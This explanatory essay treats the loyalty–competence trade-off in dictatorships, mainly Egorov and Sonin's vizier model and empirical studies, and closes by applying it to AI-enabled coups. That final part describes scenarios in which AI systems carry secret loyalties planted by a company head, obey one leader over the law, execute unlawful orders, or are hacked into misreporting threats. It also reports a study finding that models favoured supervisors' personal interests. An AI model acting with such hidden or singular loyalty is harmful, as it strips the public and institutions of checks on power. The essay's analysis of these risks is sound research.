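# The loyalty–competence trade-off in dictatorships and AI-enabled concentration of power

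## Why would a ruler choose a less able subordinate, and how often does it happen?

The loyalty–competence trade-off is a ruler's choice between an able subordinate who is more likely to betray him and a less able one who is safer. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain why dictators so often give important posts to relatives, old comrades and people of no visible talent, and why their governments work badly as a result. Writers on artificial intelligence are also interested in it, because a machine that was both able and obedient might spare a ruler the choice.

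Choosing less able subordinates is puzzling because bad government is dangerous to the ruler himself. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian leader, called a mass meeting to display his support and was visibly surprised by the crowd's anger. The day before he lost power in Egypt in 2011, Hosni Mubarak seemed unaware of how unpopular he was. Vladimir Putin ordered the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, apparently on poor intelligence about Ukraine's forces and his own. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorship, use these three cases to set out the puzzle: a ruler needs good information to survive, yet dictators end up, "almost as a rule", among loyal people who cannot supply it. Long-run economic growth presents a similar puzzle. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay for decades has good reason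 to make his country prosper, but countries that keep one leader for decades account for more than their share of growth failures.

### Why ability is dangerous

Economists call a person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. The agent usually knows things the principal doesn't, and wants different things. In business, the two sign a contract and a court enforces it. A dictator has no court above him, and this is a weakness. If he promises his security chief a fortune for faithful service, nothing obliges him to pay once the danger has passed. His threat to execute traitors is also limited, because he can carry it out only if the treason fails. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Sonin and Egorov, 2004) bases its theory on this commitment problem.

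In the model, a ruler employs a vizier to judge how dangerous a plot is and advise him what to do. An enemy may attempt a coup and may offer the vizier a bribe to lie about it. The ruler values a vizier who can tell a hopeless plot from a serious one, because this spares him needless precautions against harmless plotters. But the same skill lets the vizier see when a plot is likely to succeed, and so when it is safe to change sides. A less able vizier wants a much larger bribe, because he can't tell whether he might be joining a hopeless conspiracy and sharing the conspirators' punishment.

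Nobody in this story is loyal by temperament. Loyalty means only that the vizier reports honestly although someone will pay him to lie, and it follows from what he expects to gain and lose. A ruler who feels secure can afford the better adviser. A frightened one takes the duller man and accepts worse advice. (The next section sets out the formal model that turns this into a result.)

Georgy Egorov, now at Northwestern University, and Konstantin Sonin, now at the University of Chicago, circulated the paper in late 2004 with the subtitle "Agency Problems in Dictatorships". In the abstract of that version, the two economists argued that a dictator cannot commit himself to any punishment short of death for failed plotters, and gave this as one reason why democracies generally have more talented people in government. The *Journal of the European Economic Association* published the paper in 2011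 under a new subtitle, "Endogenizing the Loyalty–Competence Trade-off". To endogenize the trade-off is to derive it from the model instead of assuming it, and the paper was new in doing this. It derived rulers' long-standing suspicion of clever ministers from the ministers' own incentives. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, who has since worked on a successor model, calls theirs the first model of the trade-off in autocracies (Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*). In a 2013 Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, Sonin called it a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but poor for precise forecasts.

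### Chauffeurs, cousins and eunuchs

Egorov and Sonin describe the historical evidence in their original paper as anecdotal. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines made his former chauffeur, Fabian Ver, chief of staff of the armed forces. Saddam Hussein put relatives in charge of Iraq's intelligence services regardless of their expertise, and treated his army's best commanders as threats to himself. Sonin wrote in his column that in the last months of the Second World War, Hitler replaced professional military leaders with men who had helped him found the Nazi Party. Another standard example is Stalin's secret police, the NKVD. The historian Paul Gregory describes many of its members as poorly educated and less capable than other Soviet bureaucrats.

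Examples like these show that rulers sometimes choose less able subordinates, but not how often, because someone collecting examples of incompetent cronies has no reason to record competent ministers. Gehlbach describes some cases that such a collection would leave out. Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his fifteen years in power on İsmet İnönü, an able diplomat and strategist who succeeded him as president of Turkey. Stalin's right-hand man, Vyacheslav Molotov, was less able than Trotsky but wasn't the nonentity Trotsky described. Idi Amin of Uganda had no regular deputy and often served as his own minister of defence.

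Some rulers tried to get both loyalty and ability by choosing able servants who they hoped could never replace them. Byzantine and Chinese emperors gave high office to eunuchs, who could not found a dynasty, and Byzantine custom also barred eunuchs from the throne. One of them, Justinian's general Narses, completed the reconquest of Italy in the sixth century. Later Byzantine emperors relied on the Varangian Guard, foreign soldiers, many from Scandinavia, who had no local family or following.

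However, a eunuch who can't reign can still betray the ruler to someone who can. In ninth-century China, palace eunuchs who commanded troops installed and removed Tang emperors. The vizier in Egorov and Sonin's theory is similar, in that he doesn't want the throne himself but takes a bribe from a man who does.

### Counting the underachievers

Argentina has the best data on whether secret policemen are mediocre. Scharpf and Gläßel (2020), in *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations*, studied Intelligence Battalion 601, the unit at the centre of the surveillance, kidnapping and killing of alleged subversives between 1975 and 1983. They matched its membership list to the career records of all 4,287 officers who graduated from the army's academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152 served in the battalion. They measured ability by class rank at graduation. An otherwise average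 infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of serving in the battalion if he graduated top of his class and a 9% chance if he graduated bottom.

The gap is large and remained after a range of statistical controls. Still, more than nine in ten of the worst graduates never joined, and class rank explains only a small part of who did. Class rank is also a mixed measure, based mostly on academic work and military leadership and partly on athletics and discipline. A cadet could do badly in all of these and still be good at detecting conspiracies.

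Scharpf and Gläßel's explanation starts with the officers rather than the ruler. Officers with poor early results rarely got the advanced training that led to the higher ranks, and the Argentine army retired those it repeatedly passed over for promotion. Secret police work offered them a second chance, while more successful officers had no need to take on work that was unpleasant and carried a stigma. Many of the battalion's members later gained places at the Higher War School. The regime had good reason to accept volunteers who depended on its favour. Scharpf and Gläßel's newer book, *Making a Career in Dictatorship*, adds case studies from Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and The Gambia. In *The secret police playbook*, they use the book to argue against the common belief that fanatics fill secret police organisations.

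In *Mao's last revolution*, Bai and Zhou (2019) examined Mao Zedong's choice of subordinates by assembling biographies of the members of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee from 1945 to 1982. An earlier conference version, *'Mao's Last Revolution'*, reports that mediocre members often replaced competent ones during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76. Bai and Zhou think the consolidation of the new regime had raised the stakes for Mao, so he came to see able colleagues more as challengers than as helpers. The political scientist Victor Shih calls the result a "coalition of the weak". It is hard to generalise from this decade, though, because the Cultural Revolution also attacked schooling and expertise for ideological reasons, and such a purge would have hit competent people even if Mao had feared none of them.

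### Does the choice follow the danger?

If insecurity drives the choice, rulers should favor loyalty more when they are in more danger. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) tests this with more than 10,000 appointments of some 1,200 senior officers in the Chinese army. It counts an officer as loyal if he had served in the same region or office as a future or current top leader, and as professional if he had combat experience or higher education. In quiet periods, 21% of the generals on the Central Committee had a career tie to a paramount leader. Around the party congresses of 1987 and 2012, when open splits or mass protest threatened the leadership, 39% did. Foreign danger favored combat experience instead. In the late 1990s, when tension over Taiwan was high, 23% of these generals had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6% at other times.

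These numbers fit the theory closely, but they reflect a small change between only two congresses. The Central Committee has about 200 full members, and roughly a fifth of them are current or former officers, so the rise from 21% to 39% amounts to seven or eight seats. In *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, Jetter and Swasito (2024) reproduced all of Mattingly's main results from Mattingly's database, then tried other, data-driven ways of deciding which periods count as domestically threatening. The results for domestic threat changed substantially, in some cases reversing direction. Those for foreign threat mostly kept their direction but varied in size and statistical strength. Mattingly has published a reply, but the dispute is unresolved, so the claim about domestic threat is plausible but not established.

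Mattingly's study also does not show that the well-connected generals were worse soldiers. He measured ties and experience separately and found that, across the whole period after Mao, Chinese leaders mostly wanted both. A tie to a top leader improved an officer's chances by about 19 percentage points, and combat experience improved them by about 31.

Studies of battlefield performance come closer to measuring the harm. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that the measures rulers take to prevent coups, including promoting officers for loyalty, make their armies fight worse. One of her cases is Iraq, whose army improved late in its war with Iran after Saddam Hussein loosened his control over it. Risa Brooks found something similar in Egypt, where the army did better in 1973 than in 1967 after political conflict at home had eased. Dan Reiter partly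 disagrees and argues that some rulers have found ways to protect themselves against coups without lowering the quality of their officers. A current case is the recent purge of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) predicts that the purge will hinder strategic command and large joint operations but leave ordinary units mostly unaffected, though no war has tested this prediction.

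### Rulers who got both

The strongest evidence against a universal trade-off also comes from China. *Political Selection in China* (Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim, 2014) follows the careers of provincial leaders who held office between 1993 and 2009. It counts a leader as connected if he had once worked in the same branch of the party or government at the same time as a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of top leaders who decide on promotions. It measures performance by the province's economic growth. Weak performers had poor prospects whether or not they were connected, which would not be the case if loyalty simply replaced competence. Among strong performers, connections helped a great deal. A one-standard-deviation improvement in growth raised the chance of promotion by 5.3 percentage points more for connected leaders than for others, in a sample where the average chance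 was 7%.

So connections and performance were complements, and each counted for more when an official also had the other. Jia and colleagues (2015) suggest that a shared past makes a junior official loyal, which lets the leadership promote talent without fear of it. The pattern is stronger where the provincial leader is much younger than his patron, and so less of a rival. This contradicts the claim that dictators always promote incompetent people, but it is weaker evidence against the trade-off itself. A ruler who has some other source of loyalty faces a milder version of the choice, and a party that rotates and promotes its officials over decades may provide one. The role of performance is also disputed. Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found that patronage played a major role in promotion at the very top of the party.

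The Argentine army that produced Battalion 601 also provides a counterexample. In a later chapter, summarised in Hertie School's *Christian Gläßel explores trade-offs in officer command assignments*, Gläßel and his co-authors argue that a regime can appoint capable commanders and keep them loyal by giving the most desirable posts to those most likely to be disgruntled. If so, the generals secured the loyalty of able men for regular commands and used desperate ones for the dirty work. In Iraqi Kurdistan, which is not a classic dictatorship, interviews and biographical data on senior civil servants in *Between Merit and Patronage* likewise suggest that politicians weigh merit alongside political considerations rather than trading one for the other.

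### Is it the vizier's mechanism?

Even where loyalists are less able, Egorov and Sonin's explanation may not be the right one, because four others could lead to the same appointments. A ruler who appoints his relatives will get people of average ability even if he does not fear talent. An able minister may want to take the throne himself, which Bai and Zhou think was Mao's worry. Alexei Zakharov has proposed that skilled officials stay idle in a crisis because they expect any successor to need them. In Argentina, mediocre people volunteered.

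Telling them apart would require knowing who received an offer from the plotters, what he thought of their chances, and whether the cleverer men betrayed the ruler for less. Conspirators don't keep such records. Scharpf and Gläßel noted that the components of Egorov and Sonin's mechanism are barely quantifiable and that nobody had tested them systematically. The appointment studies that Egorov and Sonin cite in their 2026 survey don't provide this evidence, because they record who got the job but not who was willing to betray the ruler.

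*Networks of coercion* (Jost and Mattingly, 2025) uses the postings of 34,140 officers to map the ties between China's civilian and military elites from 1927 to 2014. Strong military ties helped civilian politicians enter the Central Committee but then hurt their chances of reaching the Politburo Standing Committee, especially if they came from outside the leader's own network. Such ties seem to make a politician useful at lower levels but threatening near the top. This resembles Egorov and Sonin's argument, although the asset in their case is good judgement rather than military ties.

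The other study, Wagner's *Loyalty and Competence*, concerns bribes in public agencies generally, not in dictatorships. Wagner found that governments have highly competent officials in agencies where the officials have few private-sector contacts and few chances to extract bribes. We would expect this if talent is a risk only when an outsider can pay for it. But officials were also highly competent in the most powerful agencies, where disloyalty would harm a government most, and this fits that explanation less well.

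## How does Egorov and Sonin's model produce the trade-off?

The model is a short game between a ruler, his vizier and an enemy. An enemy who attacks is either strong or weak. A strong enemy wins unless the ruler takes precautions, such as arresting suspects or calling out troops. A weak enemy loses whatever the ruler does, so precautions against him are a waste. The ruler employs the vizier to tell him when he can do without them. Play goes as follows:

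1. The ruler chooses a vizier of known competence, θ, and promises him a wage, w.
2. An enemy attacks. He is strong with probability q.
3. The vizier observes the enemy. He always recognises a strong one. He recognises a weak one with probability θ, and otherwise mistakes him for strong.
4. The enemy offers the vizier a bribe, payable if the coup succeeds, to report that there is nothing to fear.
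5. The vizier reports. If he warns of a strong enemy, the ruler spends C on precautions and survives. If he doesn't, the ruler does nothing.
6. A ruler who survives finds out whether the vizier lied. He pays an honest vizier w and a liar nothing. If the enemy wins, the vizier collects the bribe.

The commitment problem arises at the last step of the game, because a fallen ruler can't punish anyone. The model assumes that the ruler will pay the wage he promised. This favors him, because a vizier who expected to receive only half the wage would betray him for half the bribe.

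### The price of a vizier

A vizier who sees that the enemy is weak has no reason to lie, because a losing enemy pays nobody. He is tempted only when the enemy looks strong. Some of these sightings are false alarms, and a less able vizier has more of them. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an enemy who looks strong really is strong is

q / [q + (1−θ)(1−q)].

If the vizier lies, he receives the bribe, b, with this probability and otherwise nothing. If he is honest, he receives w for certain. So he stays loyal as long as the bribe multiplied by this probability is no more than w, which rearranges to

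b ≤ w[1 + (1−θ)(1−q)/q].

The right-hand side is the vizier's price, the smallest bribe that would make him betray the ruler. The table shows this price for a wage of 10 when half of all attacking enemies are strong (q = 0.5). In the last column, a traitor whom the ruler catches also receives a punishment as bad for him as losing another 10.

| Competence (θ) | Attacks that look strong to him | Chance that such an enemy is strong | Bribe needed | Bribe needed with punishment |
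|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 20 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 67% | 15 | 20 |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 10 | 10 |

A vizier with no competence sees every enemy as strong. If he takes the bribe, there is an even chance that the plot is hopeless and he will lose his wage, so he demands 20. A perfectly competent vizier knows that the plot will succeed if he keeps quiet, so he risks nothing and will accept any bribe above his wage. The ruler might still want the competent vizier because he asks for precautions half as often (second column).

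The threat of punishment doesn't change the bribe needed to turn a perfectly competent vizier against the ruler. He joins only plots that will succeed, and after a successful plot the ruler can no longer punish him. Harsher punishment makes a vizier more loyal only if he might misjudge whether a plot will succeed, so a harsher ruler has more reason to prefer a less competent vizier. In their survey, Egorov and Sonin give a more extreme version, in which the vizier is paid no wage and only fear of punishment keeps him loyal. A perfectly competent vizier will then betray the ruler for any bribe, however small.

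Harsh punishment also affects who will take the job. Once a dictator has caught a traitor, he is safer killing him, whatever punishment he promised beforehand. Someone considering the post knows that he may one day be tempted to betray the dictator, guess wrong and be caught. He might still accept if he would lose only his career, but he needs a much better reason to serve if he would be killed, and talented people usually have other options. The result is negative selection, in which the terms of the job deter the people best able to do it. This fits Egorov and Sonin's comparison with democracies.

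The bribe needed to turn the vizier also depends on how strong he believes the regime to be, so propaganda can help the ruler. In the survey's simplest model of propaganda, a well-designed message can double the perceived chance that the regime is safe, provided that the chance starts below a half. If it rises from 30% to 60%, the necessary bribe for a vizier with θ = 0.5 and a wage of 10 rises from about 12 to 17.5. Egorov and Sonin conclude that the ruler can then risk appointing a more competent subordinate. This works only if the vizier believes the same propaganda as the public, which seems doubtful because his job requires him to be better informed.

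### The ruler's choice

The ruler doesn't know what the enemy will offer. Suppose that the enemy's resources are equally likely to be any amount from zero up to a maximum, A. A vizier whose price is half of A then stays loyal half the time. Let Y be the value of power to the ruler. He chooses competence and wage together to get the most out of his chance of keeping Y, after subtracting what he expects to spend on precautions and pay. The solution is

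θ = [1 − √(qA/C)] / (1−q)

w = ½(A+Y)√(qC/A) − C.

According to the first formula, the ruler chooses a more competent vizier when precautions cost more, because false alarms then do him more harm. He chooses a less competent one when enemies may be richer, because they can offer larger bribes. He also chooses a less competent one as strong enemies become more common, at least when C is below A. More of the alarms are then genuine, so he gains less from telling real alarms from false ones, and a betrayal is more likely to be fatal. This result formalizes the claim that weak and vulnerable rulers pick mediocre subordinates.

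The value of power, Y, doesn't appear in the formula for competence. A ruler with more to lose pays his vizier more but chooses the same level of competence. This is a little surprising, because the theory is often summarised as saying that frightened rulers hire incompetent viziers. In the model, the ruler can respond to higher stakes by raising pay or lowering competence, and raising pay works better. If the wage were fixed, he would have to lower competence.

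### A fault in the published solution

Unfortunately, the two formulas don't work under the assumptions of the 2011 paper. Competence can't be less than zero, and this requires

q ≤ C/A.

The wage has to be positive, or every vizier will sell out for nothing. This requires

q > 4AC/(A+Y)².

A value of q can satisfy both conditions only if 4AC/(A+Y)² is smaller than C/A, which simplifies to 2A < A + Y, or Y > A. But the paper's Assumption 1 requires Y to be below A, so under this assumption the ruler never hires a vizier of the stated competence at the stated wage.

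The problem goes beyond the formulas. Solving the ruler's problem again with Y below A shows that he never wants a vizier of middling ability. He either pays nothing and gets no loyalty or, if q is above C/Y, hires a vizier with no competence. Such a vizier warns him about every enemy, so the ruler learns nothing from him.

No correction to the 2011 article seems to have appeared. Egorov's publication list, on the Kellogg School of Management's *Research* (2022) page, includes the article but no correction. The abstracts of the 2004 and 2005 working papers describe the same trade-off but state no condition on Y and A.

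Reversing the inequality partly fixes the problem. With A = 10, Y = 20 and C = 5, the formulas then give sensible answers for q between about 0.22 and 0.5. As q rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the chosen competence falls from 0.32 to 0.18 and the wage rises from 0.8 to 1.7, as the theory predicts. But at q = 0.3 the ruler's expected payoff with this vizier is 14.1, less than the 15 he would get by dismissing the vizier and taking precautions against every enemy.

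The loyalty condition still holds, because it doesn't contain Y or A. An abler vizier will betray the ruler for a smaller bribe, however the ruler responds. This assumes that the vizier wants the enemy's money and fears losing his own, which may not be true of an AI agent in his place. But the 2011 solution does not establish that a ruler would respond by choosing a vizier of intermediate competence.

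### A sturdier version

Egorov and Sonin's newer paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026), fills much of this gap. In its model, the adviser, now called a lieutenant, can make mistakes in both directions. His competence is the probability that he reads the situation correctly, which ranges from ½ (a coin toss) to 1. The wage and the punishment are fixed. Whatever the lieutenant would gain under a new regime replaces the bribe. The ruler can't observe this gain but knows that large gains are rarer than small ones.

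The lieutenant's price still falls as his competence rises. With q = 0.5, a wage of 10 and no punishment, it is 20 for a lieutenant who guesses at random and 10 for one who always judges correctly, the same as at the two ends of the earlier table. But incompetence is more dangerous for the ruler than in the 2011 model, because an incompetent lieutenant may miss a real threat in good faith. The ruler therefore has to weigh the risk of honest error against the risk of treason.

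In the newer paper, Egorov and Sonin also state when a ruler should have an adviser. The burden of taking precautions must be small enough that a ruler with no information would always take them, but large enough that it is worth employing someone who can say when to skip them. The 2011 game does not guarantee that an adviser is worth having, and in the example above the ruler does better without one. Egorov and Sonin prove that their conditions hold for a range of parameter values, not just in a few special cases.

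Within that range, the ruler picks a less competent lieutenant when he has more to lose and a more competent one when precautions are more expensive. The popular summary of the theory, that fear leads to mediocrity, is therefore right for this version. The ruler can't raise the wage, so he can only adjust competence. Neither model establishes how far real rulers can pay higher wages instead of choosing less competent lieutenants, which is an empirical question.

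### How repression raises the stakes

A single round of the game takes the ruler's stakes as given. In practice, they depend on what will happen to him if he falls, which depends partly on how he has treated others. Sonin and Egorov extended the game over time in 2004 to study the succession problem that insecure dictators face. The 2026 paper returns to this subject by letting the winner of each power struggle decide whether to execute the loser.

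A ruler who spares a defeated rival is certain to face a challenge in the next period, either from the same man or from a new one. If he kills the rival, the probability of a challenge falls below one, but he gains a reputation as a killer. Anyone who later overthrows him will expect to be killed if he returns to power, and so has a strong reason to kill the old ruler first. Egorov and Sonin show that even a winner who has never executed anyone will execute a loser who has, provided the risk of dying naturally is small enough for a comeback to be a real worry.

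A ruler who has killed rivals will therefore be killed himself if he loses power. Because his stakes are higher, he appoints less competent but more loyal lieutenants, and his decisions get worse. Each step is the best available to him given the ones before it. The model predicts that a new leader may begin surrounded by brilliant people, but will replace them with loyalists if he kills rivals and lives long enough to feel his power weakening.

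Egorov and Sonin argue that a ruler who chose his advisers for safety in a power struggle gets the same poor advice about everything else, including wars he had no need to start. The theory can therefore also help explain the invasion of Ukraine, which didn't result from a vizier selling out to a plotter.

The model's weak point is its treatment of reputation. Players remember only whether a leader has ever repressed his opponents, and they act on that memory because the equilibrium requires it. Egorov and Sonin call this a "short-cut" and say a fuller model could include some leaders who repress in all circumstances. The spiral is plausible, but it depends on more assumptions than the loyalty condition.

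### Subordinates with other prospects

In all these versions, competence means skill at judging threats. But many officials do other work, such as running the economy, and it isn't obvious why being good at that should make them disloyal. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, explains this by the official's prospects for another job. In each period of his model, a subordinate chooses how loyal to be, which determines the dictator's chance of survival, and also carries out a separate task such as economic policy. A subordinate without a post may find one when the current dictator falls, and this gives competent people in particular less reason to be loyal.

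Dictators who care about economic results therefore hire competent people and have shorter tenures. Those who put more weight on the future hire incompetent people more often. This reverses Olson's argument about long-lived rulers. In Zakharov's model, patience makes a dictator more careful about survival and so more tolerant of incompetence, which means long tenures need not bring better economic performance.

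*Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* applies similar reasoning to armies. The dilemma is that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. But soldiers can also betray a ruler by standing aside during an uprising. According to the paper, dictators fear competent armies mainly because these armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to fight for the old one. However, a competent army will be loyal against a radical movement that threatens the whole elite, because it could not expect to keep its position under the new regime.

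A ruler need not appoint mediocre subordinates even when competent ones are dangerous to him. In a 2015 model by McMahon and Slantchev, which Egorov and Sonin contrast with their own, the ruler appoints the most competent general available and keeps him in check by underfunding him. The ruler's insecurity still harms the country, but it does so by leaving a good general with too few resources rather than by putting a bad general in charge.

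### When the vizier wants the throne

Egorov and Sonin's vizier never tries to become ruler. Scott Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are developing a model that drops this restriction. They start from the economics of relational contracts, agreements that hold without a court because both sides want the relationship to continue. An employee whose boss breaks such an agreement can normally resign. A dictator's deputy often can't, because the dictator may treat resignation as a betrayal and have him jailed or killed. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025) point out in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy* that overthrowing the ruler may be the deputy's only way out. The threat of a coup then also makes the ruler keep his promises, which Egorov and Sonin's 2011 game assumes he does.

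Ability is dangerous here for a different reason. A competent agent produces more income for the ruler but is also a greater coup threat. He also has more to gain from a coup, because the skills that make him a useful deputy would help him hold power afterwards. According to the abstract of the latest version, in the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026), rulers who govern through agents choose people who are neither too competent nor too incompetent.

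Some rulers do better without a vizier. In the 2011 game the ruler has one from the start, whereas here he meets a candidate of random ability and decides whether to appoint him. An incompetent ruler can't count on winning a struggle against his vizier. To keep the vizier content, he would have to share so much of the proceeds of power that, as Gehlbach explains, the help would no longer be worth what he gave up. Rulers are also more likely to govern alone when holding power is very lucrative even without help, as it might be in a country with large oil revenues, because a usurper would then gain more too.

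More competent rulers, on the other hand, are willing to recruit more competent agents. Gehlbach and his co-authors call this assortative matching, the term economists use for marriages between people with similar levels of education. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler's choice depends only on his danger, his stakes and his costs, not on his own ability. Researchers could test the two theories against each other by looking at gifted rulers in dangerous positions. Egorov and Sonin's theory predicts that these rulers would appoint mediocrities, as any other ruler under threat would, while Gehlbach and his co-authors would expect them to tolerate more talent than a less able ruler could in the same position.

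## Would able and obedient AI agents remove a check on power?

A ruler in Egorov and Sonin's theory can replace a competent vizier with a less competent one, but he still needs soldiers to hold the capital, officials to carry out his decisions and workers to produce what he taxes. Any of them may refuse, work slowly or change sides, so even a dictator has to keep many people reasonably content.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research group Forethought, that advanced AI could end this dependence. The report is about AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to do a soldier's or labourer's work. A leader whose army and ministries consisted of such systems, all obedient to him, could seize power with very few or no human supporters.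 Afterwards he could replace his remaining allies too.

Part of the idea predates today's AI. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Roff, 2016) urged people debating autonomous weapons to consider their domestic use as well as their use in war. One reader replied that the weapons would matter long before they replaced a whole army, because they could reduce the number of loyal soldiers a regime needs to survive. Established dictators could benefit as much as people plotting to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator who builds a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots and uses it to suppress uprisings.

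### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely.

Singular loyalty is an AI system's open obedience to one person or small group above law and institution. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because many people will press for systems that obey the law. Systems may lean that way without instructions, though. *Loyalty Capture* (November 2026) found that the eight frontier models it tested favoured their supervisor's personal interests over the organisation's. Leaders have an obvious reason to ask for obedience and often a respectable argument for it, since a head of state is usually the formal commander of the armed forces. A rule that systems obey the law instead is also hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, for example, two authorities may disagree about what the law is, and somebody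 has to decide in advance whose interpretation the system should accept.

An AI system has a secret loyalty when it covertly serves someone other than the people it appears to serve. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one. He would first replace his engineers with AI systems that openly obey him, then order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors and eventually to the systems that armies buy. In April 2025 Forethought judged that building in a secret loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work and the people doing the work would know. Automating AI research would remove the need for those people. The AI Futures Project has written a similar scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, and openly assumes that the company's chief executive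 is hungry for power.

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable systems. This is dangerous even if no army or ministry has adopted AI, because those few could secretly build weapons or hack into the state's weapons. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Exclusive access also makes the two kinds of loyalty easier to arrange. A president could ask his private AI adviser how to get obedient systems into the army, and a company head could hide a system's loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

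### A military route and a government route

Suppose tension with a rival country is rising and the armed forces hurriedly buy AI-controlled robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict. Later he orders the robots to occupy the capital, perhaps with a legal justification drafted by another AI system, and they comply. He doesn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

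In an executive coup, a head of state removes the limits on his power from inside the system. AI could help him do this without robots. A popular president could replace civil servants with AI systems that put his instructions first and make only minimal legal checks. He could then use legal powers that the state had never had the staff to exercise, and use them selectively against his opponents. He could also automate bodies that exist to restrain him, such as the electoral commission. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson named Venezuela as the best complete example of such a coup without AI. In the process he described, the leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists. With AI, a president would have less need to find loyal people.

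Forethought does not estimate how likely these two scenarios are. Both require an institution to adopt badly designed systems while lawyers, officers and journalists are watching. Forethought argues that competition and emergencies weaken this scrutiny. The argument is most persuasive for the military route, where a government that fears losing a war may consider a coup the smaller risk. The government route is slower and more visible, so opponents have more chances to stop it, but a president can take most of the steps under existing powers.

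### Refusal and bad government

Relying on human subordinates limits a ruler in two ways. If he chooses them for loyalty, he governs badly, which is the loyalty–competence trade-off. Whoever he chooses may also refuse his orders.

Forethought is mainly concerned with people's ability to refuse orders. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon was out of office within a year.

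People refuse unlawful orders partly from conscience and partly from fear of the law. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, considers a president who orders special forces to assassinate a political rival. The soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, and the law professor Jack Goldsmith has called the threat of prosecuting subordinates a very powerful check on the executive. Nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) warns that government AI agents not designed to follow the law, which it calls "AI henchmen", may carry out unlawful orders much more willingly than human employees would.

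AI could remove either check and leave the other in place. Drones of modest ability could clear a public square if they never refused orders, so a ruler could avoid being disobeyed while still getting terrible advice. An able AI adviser that refused illegal orders could help him run the economy but would not help him arrest judges.

Subordinates' refusal to obey is a more valuable check for the public than bad government is, because refusal protects people from the ruler, while bad government harms them and doesn't reliably bring the ruler down. Mubarak stayed in power for almost thirty years and Saddam Hussein for more than twenty. If able and obedient AI agents ended the trade-off between loyalty and competence, a dictatorship might make fewer blunders but also be harder to remove.

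### The vizier model without a bribe

Nobody seems to have published an application of Egorov and Sonin's vizier model to a ruler's AI agents. Forethought's reference list doesn't include the two economists, and their paper *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026) studies the advice that AI systems give to individuals, not to rulers. The calculations here apply the model this way, and they are only as reliable as its assumptions.

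Suppose that the ruler in Egorov and Sonin's 2011 game replaces his vizier with an AI agent that has no use for bribes or wages and always reports honestly. The loyalty condition then no longer matters, and the ruler's only expense is the cost of precautions, C, whenever the agent warns him. His expected payoff when someone attacks is

Y − C[1 − θ(1−q)],

where Y is the value of power, θ the agent's competence and q the chance that the enemy is strong. The expression in square brackets is the chance of a warning. It falls as competence rises, so the payoff always rises with competence. With Y = 8, C = 4 and q = 0.5, an agent with no competence warns about everything and leaves the ruler with 4. A perfectly competent one warns him half as often and leaves him with 6. There is no longer any reason to prefer the duller agent.

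The ruler survives with either agent, because a coup in this game can succeed only if the vizier betrays him. Loyalty alone therefore makes him safe, and competence only spares him unnecessary precautions. In Egorov and Sonin's newer model, where honest advisers can miss real threats, competence also helps keep the ruler in power. If half of all enemies are strong, a ruler will survive three attacks in four by following a loyal adviser who guesses at random, and all of them by following a loyal adviser who is always right.

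The agent doesn't have to be perfectly loyal for the ruler to prefer the most competent one he can get. Suppose that when the enemy looks strong, the agent reports one time in ten that there is nothing to fear, perhaps because the enemy has hacked it. If this is equally likely at every level of competence, the ruler's payoff in the first example still rises with competence, from 4 to 5.8.

The trade-off returns only if abler agents are more likely to betray the ruler, and by enough to outweigh their better judgement. If the value of power rises to 20 and everything else stays the same, an incompetent agent gives him 16 and a perfectly competent one gives him 18, provided neither ever betrays him. But if the competent agent sides with the enemy in more than a quarter of serious plots, the ruler does better with the incompetent one. So whether the risk of betrayal grows with ability matters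 more than whether AI agents ever betray anyone. Greater ability doesn't seem to bring loyalty with it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that training models only on mathematics and stories produced no comparable gain in loyalty, though this doesn't show that ability makes them less loyal.

Other theories of the trade-off depend on different human motives. The outside prospects in Zakharov's model wouldn't influence an AI agent, which has no career to protect. Gehlbach and his co-authors worry that a deputy could rule in his own right. An AI agent avoids this risk only if it doesn't seek power itself, and if it did, greater ability would make it more dangerous.

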